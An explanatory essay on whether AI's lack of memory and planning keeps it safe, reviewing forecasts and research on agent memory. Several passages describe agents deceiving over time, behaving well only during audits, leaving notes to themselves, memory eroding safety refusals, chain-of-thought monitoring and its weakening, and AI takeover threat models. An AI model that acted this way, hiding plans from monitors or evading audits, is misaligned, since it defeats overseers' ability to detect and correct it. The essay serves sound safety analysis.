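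Both papers acknowledge that errors compound in world models too. Zhang and colleagues list this as a weakness of predicting many small steps, and Wang and colleagues warn that small errors can make a plan succeed in the model's predictions but fail in reality. They deal with it by predicting in fewer, larger steps and by looking at the result of each action before planning the next. Language-model agents can do both, by outlining a task before filling in the details and by running a program to see whether it works. LeCun's design may still turn out better, especially for robots, but not because his systems are free of the compounding errors his formula describes.

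Work on world models is also at an early stage, and guiding a simulated ant through a maze is much simpler than organising Ana's dinner. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that companies in this field, including AMI Labs, were attracting a lot of money but saying little about what they would sell, and that even some of their partners didn't know exactly what they were working on. Begeek thought the companies were keeping quiet to protect their ideas from competitors. If world models are still solving small simulated tasks in several years, while language models handle longer and longer jobs, LeCun will have been wrong about which design to back.

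### Kambhampati's outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, comes from the older field of automated planning, in which programs search for a sequence of actions and prove that it reaches the goal. He thinks a language model instead recalls and recombines plans like those in its training text, which often produces a plausible plan but doesn't establish that it will work. He also thinks the model can't reliably check its own plans, because checking a plan takes the same kind of reasoning as making one.

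Kambhampati still sees a use for language models in planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues propose using the model to generate candidate plans. A separate checker program tests each one, for instance by confirming that every action is possible at the point where it occurs. The checker reports any fault to the model, which tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out. If the checker is sound, a plan that breaks its rules never gets through, although the system may fail to find any plan.

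For the birthday dinner, it would be easy to write a program that checks whether two dishes need the oven at the same time or whether any recipe contains nuts, but no program can confirm that the guests will enjoy sitting next to each other. On Kambhampati's view, AI should therefore improve quickly at planning where somebody can write a reliable checker, and much more slowly elsewhere. AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, fits this view well.

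His position would be hard to defend if models, without outside help, regularly made correct plans for unfamiliar kinds of problem and could tell which of their plans were correct. Models that reason before answering already do some of their own checking, so the boundary between what a model can do alone and what requires outside help has become less clear since 2024.

Even if Kambhampati is entirely right about what a language model can do by itself, customers can still buy a system that plans. It will combine a language model with a checker, much as a coding agent combines one with a set of tests. The forecast that planning will arrive doesn't depend on the model being able to plan alone.

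### Patel on learning from experience

The most influential argument about memory came from Patel, who was not sceptical of AI in general. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (June 2025), he wrote that he had spent probably more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He rated them about five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, which he thought impressive, but they stayed at that level. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what his audience liked, and a model had no way to do the same.

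Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. As soon as one student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Better notes won't solve this, because much of what a player knows can't be written down.

The comparison is aimed at stored notes with retrieval, the kind of memory that most products have. Patel also gave an example from programming, where notes ought to work best. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises long sessions to shorten them. It would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

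He couldn't see how to fit continual learning into existing models within a few years. Still, he gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job, in any white-collar work, as easily as a person does. He expected developers to release a crude version first, and thought a full solution would suddenly make models much more valuable, because every copy could use what the others had learned.

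In a reply below the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said he thought the gap between how people and models learn was one of degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and models can do this through reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but were improving at both. He also thought that other weaknesses were the main thing holding models back on most useful tasks, including software engineering.

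The other reply came from one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The writer accepted that continual learning might take until 2032 at the normal pace of research, but expected AI to speed up research enough that ideas otherwise expected around 2032 would arrive by the end of 2028.

Patel still held this position in December 2025, when he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people might take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces his related argument about the heavy spending on training models in particular skills, such as using Excel. He argued that either models would soon learn such skills on the job, making that training pointless, or AGI was not imminent.

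On 13 November 2026 Patel announced that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

One reason is that AI already speeds up AI research. Patel cites METR, which evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

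Patel's other main reason is progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He accepts that models are much better at answering well-defined questions than at asking deep ones, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, because a developer can measure whether a change improves a model without having a theory of why. Many advances also combine ideas that people already had. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and a friend of Patel's at Anthropic thinks researchers could have invented it two years sooner.

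On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He did not say that models now learn on the job, but he thinks a system with that weakness can still do the research that removes it. This avoids his own dilemma, since the models that bring AGI would not need to learn on the job themselves. The *AI 2027* writer had given him a similar reply seventeen months earlier.

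The weak point is the assumption that progress on things developers can measure will produce an ability that is hard to measure. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is choosing the measures and obtaining the data. Patel answered with examples of tests that would measure general ability, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. That is a reasonable test of quick learning, but it is less clear that it shows whether an assistant understands one person's taste after six months.

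Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, doubts the same step in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He agrees that within a few years the models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run experiments on many chips. He expects this to make research far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

The 2025 essay would be wrong if, well before 2032, an assistant knew Patel's preferences as well as a long-serving editor does. The 2026 essay will look wrong if AI comes to do most of the research at the leading companies and Patel still needs a human editor a few years later.

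### Longer timelines

Others expect working agents, but much later than the companies do. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that "the year of agents" would more likely take a decade. Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, pointed out that Karpathy's definition of an agent is more demanding than most people's, since he means a system treated "almost like an employee or an intern". OpenAI announced its research intern eleven months later. It still needed too much help to prove Karpathy wrong, but his estimate of a decade already looks rather long.

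Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still held a longer timeline in late 2026, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 27 November 2026). *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier podcast with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which engines mattered but so did changes in farming, law, finance and transport.

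Erdil's main disagreement with people who have shorter timelines is about whether AI can keep improving itself on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He gives a 10–20% chance that such self-improvement will produce about ten years of progress in six months at some point in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50% and expects weaknesses such as slow learning to "melt away" once it happens. Erdil's view implies steadier growth that depends on chips and data as well as ideas. If models improved as much in one year as they had in the previous five, without an unusual increase in chips, that would be strong evidence against his view.

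But Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, and his forecast doesn't support the hope that AI will lack planning and memory until then. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. Some of those games take dozens of hours, and a bad decision can hurt the player much later. A system that could beat all of them would have to plan and keep track of what it had learned during the game.

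### Whether anyone expects no AI to gain them

Someone who wants AI to go without memory and planning could take lasting comfort only if no AI system will gain them, and none of the people discussed here claims that. Columbia Engineering reported that LeCun believes machines can reach human-level intelligence, and he has founded a company to build the abilities he says language models lack. He has separate reasons for thinking AI will be safe. Kambhampati has published a method for planning with a language model, Howard was looking for a way to overcome the problem, and even in 2025 Patel put the chance of memory arriving by 2032 at 50%.

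The claim would be hard to defend. People remember and plan, so physical systems can do both, and AlphaGo could already plan at Go. A defender would have to explain why machines can plan in narrow settings but never in broad ones.

If the design of language models rules out memory and planning, that protects people only until somebody makes another design work. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about how long that might take. One thought that companies could probably build true continual learning already but had practical and economic reasons not to, and that they would be much more interested if their present methods stopped improving. Another thought that a system had to learn continually from the start, because the ability couldn't be added to a model trained to imitate text, and that companies were already working on every available approach. If the first reader is right, a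 plateau in language models would send more researchers and money into other designs, unless investors had lost patience with AI by then.

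## The case that missing capabilities keep AI safe

Even if AI systems eventually gain memory and planning, the lack of these capabilities could protect people until then and give them time to prepare. Four arguments for being less worried about AI are based on something that AI systems can't do, or can't do yet.

### Harm that needs several abilities at once

If a harm requires several abilities together, a system that lacks any one of them can't cause it:

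1. A system can cause a certain harm only if it has abilities A, B, C and D.
2. This system lacks ability C.
3. Therefore this system can't cause that harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The argument is also convenient for a developer, who has to show only that the system lacks one capability and can ignore how good it is at everything else.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to human extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues asked whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. They thought that even all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. Some methods might work, such as releasing a few hundred megatons of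 greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. But the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to support it. Vermeer concludes that the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing. He also accepts that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

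The first premise fails if the list of needed abilities is wrong. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such risks, replied that those who seize power rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI that took control in a similar way could then do whatever it liked, without needing to hurry.

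The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it was, because Germany also had an army in the country. The reply doesn't explain how an AI would get the equivalent of that army, but it does show that a list of what extinction requires is no use to someone who fears losing control. Vermeer deliberately studied only extinction and left out lesser catastrophes.

Writers on loss of control have their own lists, which also differ. The International AI Safety Report's list includes evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take eight properties from published threat models, including persuasion, strategic deception and a system's ability to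 copy itself to other computers. Memory is not one of the eight, and some of them, such as self-preservation, are tendencies more than abilities. Every one of these lists includes some form of concealment, so a system that couldn't hide anything would be more reassuring than one that couldn't, say, copy itself.

The second premise can be true and still give no protection, because people or tools may supply the missing ability. RAND's full report assumed that an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, but the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that the AI could steal money and hire people instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control, but adds that people could cause one by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. The premise should therefore be that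 the system lacks ability C even with the help of every person and tool it can reach, which is much harder to establish.

People can also easily overestimate how much protection a long list of missing abilities gives. As an illustration, if each of four needed abilities has an independent 50% chance of arriving by some date, the chance that all four arrive is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With three separate routes to the harm, each needing its own four abilities, the chance that at least one opens is about 18%. But the same training improves many of a language model's abilities, so they often improve together. If all four abilities depended entirely on one general improvement, even a single route would have a 50% chance of opening. The number of missing abilities is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows whether they are likely to arrive together.

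### A system that forgets each session

According to the argument from forgetting, a lack of memory keeps AI safe because a system that starts each session afresh can't carry out a harmful plan that takes months.

In the 2026 essay *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, Columbia University computer scientist Chad DeChant argues that an agent carrying out a deception in several stages must keep track of what it has done and what it has told people. He thinks complex deception would be difficult or even impossible without episodic memory, which is memory of particular events one took part in. If the dinner assistant padded the butcher's bill every year and kept the difference, for example, it would need to know what was on last year's false receipt in case the host compared it with this year's. An agent that remembered its past could also learn when safety audits usually take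 place and behave well during them.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, cites studies of patients with damage to brain areas involved in memory. When asked to imagine future events, the patients described scenes with little detail or coherence. Language models are built very differently from brains, so this is only suggestive. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that AI agents often choose actions that make sense one at a time but lead away from the overall goal. This supports the argument from forgetting, but it is also why developers add memory, so that the agent keeps track of the overall goal.

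Some long deceptions don't need memory. DeChant notes that an agent can always deny everything. A model with fixed weights also tends to make the same choice in the same situation, so it could pad every bill without remembering earlier ones. An agent that can write a file or email itself may be able to leave instructions for its next session, even if nobody meant to give it a memory.

DeChant's main experimental evidence is also weak for this purpose. When researchers pressured GPT-4 to act illegally in a simulation, it deceived people about three times as often if it had a scratchpad to reason in. But a scratchpad that lasts for one session only gives the model space to reason, so the result is little evidence of what a system would do with memories from earlier months.

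Herd raised a different difficulty in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, arguing that memory can change what a model in effect aims at, even if its values stay the same. How people act on their values depends on what they believe. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring any more about animals than before. A developer might train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If the model then concludes that some AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion, it will apply the same values very differently from then on. A model without lasting memory might reach the same conclusion but would lose it at the end of the session.

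When Herd wrote this in April 2025, he had little evidence beyond anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware, and he called for experiments. Five months later, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) published one in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent work through three rounds of software problems and write down strategies to reuse. With these strategies in its context window, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. This isn't quite what Herd described, because the agent had not decided that anybody new counted as a person, but it shows that notes alone can undo much of a model's safety training.

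In a second test, Shao and colleagues gave models invented records of past cases and how well each had gone. In more than 60% of the test cases, leading models copied approaches that had earned good feedback, even where doing so harmed the user. One medical assistant, whose records showed success with reassurance and breathing exercises, recommended them to someone who had been shot.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked at how the risk grows with time. They gave AI office assistants a long stream of ordinary work, such as messages to a medical practice, and periodically asked them the same 40 questions with and without the accumulated memory. They counted a failure only if the assistant answered safely without memory and unsafely with it, and if they could trace the unsafe part to a stored note. In a typical failure, the assistant put one diabetic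 patient's treatment details into a reply to another.

Failures usually became more common as memory grew. On the simulated streams, they reached roughly 30–50% for designs that searched widely through old notes, but stayed fairly flat, often at 10–20%, for a design that favoured recent ones. The questions were chosen because they tended to cause failures, so ordinary users would see lower rates. The comparison is still careful, because the questions stayed the same while the memory grew.

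Other experiments found smaller-scale versions of the problem. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored in agents' memory preferences such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, then gave the agents tasks to which these didn't apply. The preferences still affected the tool settings that all eight models chose. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), memory raised the average rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%.

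The failures in these experiments were leaks, bad habits and excessive eagerness to please. None involved a model pursuing a secret aim for months, so the argument from forgetting may well be right that today's agents would find a long, complicated deception hard to sustain. But the experiments do show that results from testing a model without memory can't be assumed to apply once memory is added.

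Memory can also make an agent easier to supervise, since it leaves a record that people can inspect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looked at the notes an assistant had retrieved before it answered. The monitor predicted about 97% of failures in one setting and 98% in the other, though with many false alarms.

### LeCun's comparison with early aircraft

LeCun thinks it is too early to worry about controlling superhuman AI because no one has a design for it yet. In a post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he compared such worry to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. He expects people to make AI safe as they did cars and aeroplanes, by refining it step by step. According to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he has also compared regulating AI to regulating jet airliners in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the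 first jet flew.

This argument is stronger than the hope that AI will stay weak. An engineer in 1920 could not have known which parts of a jet engine would fail, and rules written then would probably have dealt with the wrong dangers. LeCun is trying to build systems with memory and planning, so he doesn't rely on their staying absent. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks designers can build in guardrails that limit what such a system may do in pursuit of its objectives.

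Whether this works depends on warning time. Let *W* be the time between the first clear sign that a dangerous design works and the first system that could do irreversible harm. Let *R* be the time people take to recognise the sign and agree to act, and *S* the time they then need to make the design safe. Waiting is reasonable only if

*R* + *S* ≤ *W*.

If recognising the sign takes two years and the engineering takes five, we need at least seven years of warning. Nobody knows these numbers for AI, but the recent history of planning suggests that *W* could be short. OpenAI released o1 only nine months after Howard complained about language models' planning. LeCun's estimates have shortened too. In an early comment quoted by Muehlhauser, he put any risk of an AI catastrophe at least a few decades away. At a later press event covered by 21st Century Chronicle, he said that human-level AI would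 take years if not decades.

AI might shorten *S* as well, by doing some of the safety research. But the first two theses of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) are that AI safety won't be solved on its own and that an "AI scientist" won't solve it either. Its sixth is that humanity can survive a superintelligence that is not aligned with human aims.

The comparison with aircraft also assumes that people will notice early failures and survive them. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. After two broke up in the air in early 1954, killing everyone on board, airlines stopped flying it. Investigators traced the problem to metal fatigue, and others could learn from the crashes. An editor's note in *Yann LeCun*, Time's interview with him, makes a related point, that aviation became safe through deadly trial and error. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be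 unable to detect the most severe losses of control, work out what caused them, or recover from them. In such a case, people would have no chance to build an improved version.

LeCun would reply that nobody will build a dangerous system without first testing smaller ones. That is plausible for the systems he is designing. But companies are mainly building language models, and LeCun agrees with many of his critics that these can't be controlled. He thinks language models are safe because they aren't powerful enough to be a threat. If he is wrong about their limits, the guardrails he proposes won't help, because they are for a different kind of system.

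Some of the safety work can also start before the technology is mature. Researchers had more to study in AI agents in 2025 than in turbojets in 1920. Herd suggested testing how memory affects AI agents while the agents were still fairly incompetent, and Shao and others did so.

### Reasoning that people can read

Another possible safeguard is that models may be unable to do difficult reasoning without writing it down. Models such as o1 reason in a chain of thought, a series of written steps. If a harmful plan is too complicated to work out any other way, the model will have to write it down, and someone can read it.

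*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls monitoring a model's chain of thought a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check the reasoning for an intention to misbehave. Overseers could then catch a plan before the model acted on it. Such monitoring directly addresses concealment, an ability that every list of dangerous capabilities included in some form.

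The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that such monitoring is imperfect and will miss some misbehaviour. A simple harmful act may not need any written reasoning. A model might also write down reasons other than the ones behind its answer, and a plan spread over many sessions might look harmless in each one. Future models may not keep reasoning in readable text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

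Readable reasoning is therefore a useful safeguard while it lasts, but developers have to keep checking that it still works. They could also lose it by accident, for example by adopting a more efficient design that does more of its reasoning in numbers instead of words.

### A hope, a measured lack and a deliberate omission

People who say that an AI system "doesn't have" an ability can mean different things. Suppose Ana worries that her host's AI assistant will tell the other guests about her health. If the host tells her that assistants will never be able to remember that sort of thing, that is a hope. If the host opened a new session, asked what the assistant knew about Ana, and found that it knew nothing, that is a measured lack. If the host switched off the assistant's memory, that is a deliberate omission.

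Anyone who relies on the hope that AI will continue to lack an ability has to explain why every known way of building that ability will fail, and tests of current models can't show that. Mowshowitz told his readers to give up this hope. LeCun's hope is more modest, since he expects the abilities to arrive but thinks there will be enough time to make them safe.

Showing that a system lacks an ability requires evidence about that particular system, including which tools it had during the test and how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out. The assistant might have stored Ana's allergy under "menus", where the host's question didn't retrieve it. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could contribute to a loss of control, and found weaknesses in this kind of evidence throughout. Only one study was sound enough to support a firm judgement, and it provided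 evidence against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

Uuk and his co-authors are right not to conclude that those models are safe, even if loss of control requires situational awareness. Under strict scoring, the combined evidence makes situational awareness "highly implausible", but under generous scoring it could become "weakly plausible". The studies also covered models available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, so weak evidence that a model has such an ability is not good evidence that it lacks it.

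An AI system can also gain a capability it lacked when tested, even if no one releases a new model, as the experiments with growing memories showed. This is also a problem for formal safety arguments from Google DeepMind and Anthropic that rely on what a model can't do.

Relying on a deliberate omission requires evidence that the developer really left the ability out, that users and tools can't put it back, and that the developer has a reason to keep it out when customers ask for it. Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it, depends on such an omission. On a smaller scale, switching off the dinner assistant's memory achieves little if it can search the host's email and find last year's message about Ana's allergy.

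An agent's memories are easier to withhold than public knowledge. DeChant points out that an agent with internet access can look up public information that its developer removed from its training. Its own history is not on the internet, so whoever controls its memories can withhold them. To make this control possible, he recommends that people be able to read and delete the memories and separate them from the rest of the system, and that the agent be unable to edit them. OpenClaw, one of the agent platforms that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested, stores memories in plain text files, which people can easily read, delete and separate, but which the agent can also edit.

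## How AI systems gained memory, and what is still missing

Between 2023 and 2026, developers gave language models memory mainly by saving text and showing it to the model again. They lengthened context windows, had agents summarise their earlier work, and stored notes that a program could search. Researchers also worked on updating the model's weights from experience, but most products still keep the weights fixed after release.

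To compare the four, suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI assistant to file each invoice under the month the work was done, even if the invoice arrived later. The next week, the bookkeeper makes an exception for the landlord's invoices, which go under the month they arrive. The assistant has to follow both instructions for years.

### Keeping the whole conversation

The simplest method is to keep everything in the conversation, so the model rereads the filing rule with every new invoice. In March 2023 the largest version of GPT-4 could take in 32,768 tokens. By November 2026, Froger, Bettini and colleagues could run Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with context windows of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words (*No Reset*, 2026). That is about 30 times as much text, and enough for months of the bookkeeper's correspondence.

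The drawback is that the model has to process the history repeatedly. If each of 40 tasks adds 20,000 tokens, and the model processes everything so far once per task, it processes 16.4 million tokens in total, compared with 800,000 if it starts each task afresh. Developers can avoid some of this work by reusing the results of earlier processing, but the amount of computation still grows with the history.

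Models also tend to use a very long history badly. Froger and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, ran the tasks from standard tests one after another in a single session, instead of starting the agent with an empty history each time as is normally done. In one test, the agent fixed up to 40 problems in the same software project. With a context window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of older work, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as they did on separate tasks.

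With a million-token window, which held up to 900,000 tokens of unedited history, all three models in the study did worse than when they did each task separately, with no memory of the earlier ones. GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 percentage points lower, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower. The bookkeeper's assistant could therefore overlook the landlord exception even if it was in the window, among hundreds of old invoices.

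### Summarising earlier work

When the context window is nearly full, an agent can have the model summarize the older part of the history, then delete the original and continue from the summary. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this automatically (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026).

A summary takes little space, but whoever writes it has to guess what will matter later. The assistant might keep "file invoices by month of work" and leave out the landlord. Patel had this problem with Claude Code in 2025, when a summary left out the reason for a change and the agent undid the change.

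The losses also build up, because each new summary condenses the last one. If each summary independently has a 95% chance of keeping the landlord exception, the exception has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. Real summaries probably do better, since a line that has survived several times is likely to be one the model treats as important.

Froger and colleagues measured how much summarising early hurts performance by cutting the window to 32,000 tokens in a test where agents handle email, calendars and contacts on a simulated phone. Accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points even on separate tasks. In the long sessions, two of the three models wrote more than they did on separate tasks, because they had to work out again what the summaries had dropped. Developers therefore can't solve the problem simply by lengthening the window or summarising sooner, since each change reduces one kind of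 failure but increases the other.

### Storing notes and searching them

Notes can outlast the session, like the one about Ana's nuts. The assistant saves "Invoices: file by month of work, except landlord", and a search retrieves it when the next invoice arrives, perhaps a year later. Each note takes little computing to save and retrieve, and the bookkeeper can read and correct the notes.

An assistant's memory can fail at any step. The assistant may not save the exception, or the search may not find it. If the rule changes, the search may return the old version along with the new one. *MEMPROBE*, a test of five memory systems, tried to reconstruct what each system had retained about a user and compared the result with the truth. The systems scored about 0.6, and less when they could retrieve only the top few notes. Agents completed nearly all the tasks in the test even with no memory, so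 a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant remembers much.

A correct note can also do harm if an agent uses it for the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code in 12 rounds and saved skills as it went. The experimenters kept the saved skills the same and changed only which kinds of task the agent could retrieve them for. That change determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of task improved or harmed the agent's overall performance. The bookkeeper's rule would cause the same problem if the assistant started using it to file bank statements.

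Agents also save programs, which can contain unchecked assumptions. In one of Froger's sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The agent kept the script and reused it in later tasks, whether or not the phone had more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The agents chose which kind of script to write, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but a fixed limit could cause failures by making a script miss items it needs.

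### Changing the weights

To teach the model itself the filing rule, somebody collects examples of correctly filed invoices, has the model predict where each one goes, and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce errors. After enough examples, the assistant files by month of work without a note. It could also learn things the bookkeeper never put into words, such as which suppliers tend to misdate their invoices.

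This takes many examples and a lot of computing, and each customer would need their own weights. The bookkeeper also has no line of text to delete when the rule changes. Some methods reduce the computing needed by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of extra weights.

The best-known failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task makes the model worse at what it could already do. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) dates the discovery of this problem in neural networks to 1989.

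A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training on a new task can make a model worse at an old one. Both weights start at 1. The model's answer to the old task is *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 2, so it starts out correct. Its answer to the new task is *a* alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, because *b* has no effect on the new task. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old task is 4 instead of 2.

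The model could have handled both tasks correctly with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. Training didn't find that solution because the new examples contained no information about the old task. A language model has billions of weights instead of two, but they also serve many tasks at once, so training it on the bookkeeper's invoices could make it worse at French.

Researchers have several remedies. They can mix old examples in with the new ones, which in the toy model would push *b* down to −1. They can also penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or add new weights for the new task. *Continual Learning Exam* traces versions of all three to research on deep neural networks in 2016 and 2017. Mixing in old examples works well if the developer still has suitable ones and has the resources to train on them again, which is easier once every few months in a data centre than every evening for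 each customer.

### Google's Nested Learning

Google proposed a different remedy in November 2025. As Herd did, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people who can't form new memories, but it traces the problem to how often the parts of a model change.

They argue that the parts of a transformer update at only two speeds. The attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the context window, responds to every new token but keeps nothing once the text is gone. The layers that hold what the model learned in training never change after training ends, so they retain nothing from the text that the attention mechanism processes.

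Nested Learning adds update speeds between these two. Parts of the model that update often learn and forget quickly, while parts that update rarely retain what they have learned for longer. A fast part would learn the bookkeeper's rule at once. If the rule kept coming up, slower parts would learn it too, and the model could partly recover it from them after the fast part had lost it.

Google built a prototype called Hope on this principle. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) reported that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several newer designs, and was better than other recent designs at finding facts planted in long documents. Google also tested it on learning a new language and new categories. These results support the idea, but predicting text well and finding planted facts are far from learning a job over several months.

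Behrouz and Mirrokni wrote that the aim was to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. A model that keeps learning indefinitely seems unlikely to avoid it completely, since a fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount of information. A better design could still make the model forget more slowly, or forget mostly things that nobody needs.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), published seven months later, argues that this kind of learning is not enough. It depends on recall, so it mainly strengthens what comes up often. The landlord exception comes up every month, but a rule for closing the accounts in December might fade before anyone needs it again. The update also depends only on the text in front of the model, so it can miss how new knowledge fits with old. The paper notes that the human brain does some of this work later, during rest and sleep.

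### What the companies released

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, was the year's most explicit announcement about memory. It introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, with a feature called Active Memory, which Meta defined as "carrying important context about you across conversations" and retrieving the details that matter for the current task. A second feature, Active Focus, keeps the model working towards a goal when it runs into obstacles.

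Meta had launched an assistant called Muse the month before. According to *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026), it could already work across apps, use personal information and continue tasks in the background. Meta released Muse Wonder first to developers and users of Muse Code, its coding product, and said it would "soon" reach the assistant.

Meta's announcement explains what Active Memory is for, but not how it works. The word "retrieving" suggests that the system looks up stored notes, and nothing in the description requires the model's weights to change. Meta reported leading results on memory tests, but without knowing the method, outsiders can't tell which of the failures described above Active Memory avoids.

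The table lists Muse Wonder alongside earlier steps by the four companies, but it doesn't include all their products. Where a date begins with "by", the feature may be older than the source that describes it.

| Date | Company | What it released or published | Form of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4, with up to 32,768 tokens of context | Context window only |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | Claude with 100,000 tokens of context | Context window only |
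| May 2023 | Google | The statement that Gemini was "built to enable" memory | None yet |
| By June 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Code, which summarises long sessions | Summaries |
| November 2025 | Google | Hope, a research prototype described by Behrouz and Mirrokni | Weights that keep changing |
| By June 2026 | OpenAI | Codex, which also summarises long sessions, according to Asawa and colleagues | Summaries |
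| By October 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude Cowork and Codex, which save memories and reusable skills, according to *Continual Learning Exam* | Stored notes |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder, with Active Memory | Kept across conversations, by an undisclosed method |

Hope is the only entry that learns by changing its weights, and Google presented it as a proof of concept. As far as the companies have explained, the systems that customers could use all stored their memories as text.

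### Measuring what an agent learns from experience

An assistant that saves notes may not get better at its job. Asawa and colleagues built *Continual Learning Bench* to test whether agents improve with experience. It consists of six series of related problems, in areas such as software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each series has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the problems.

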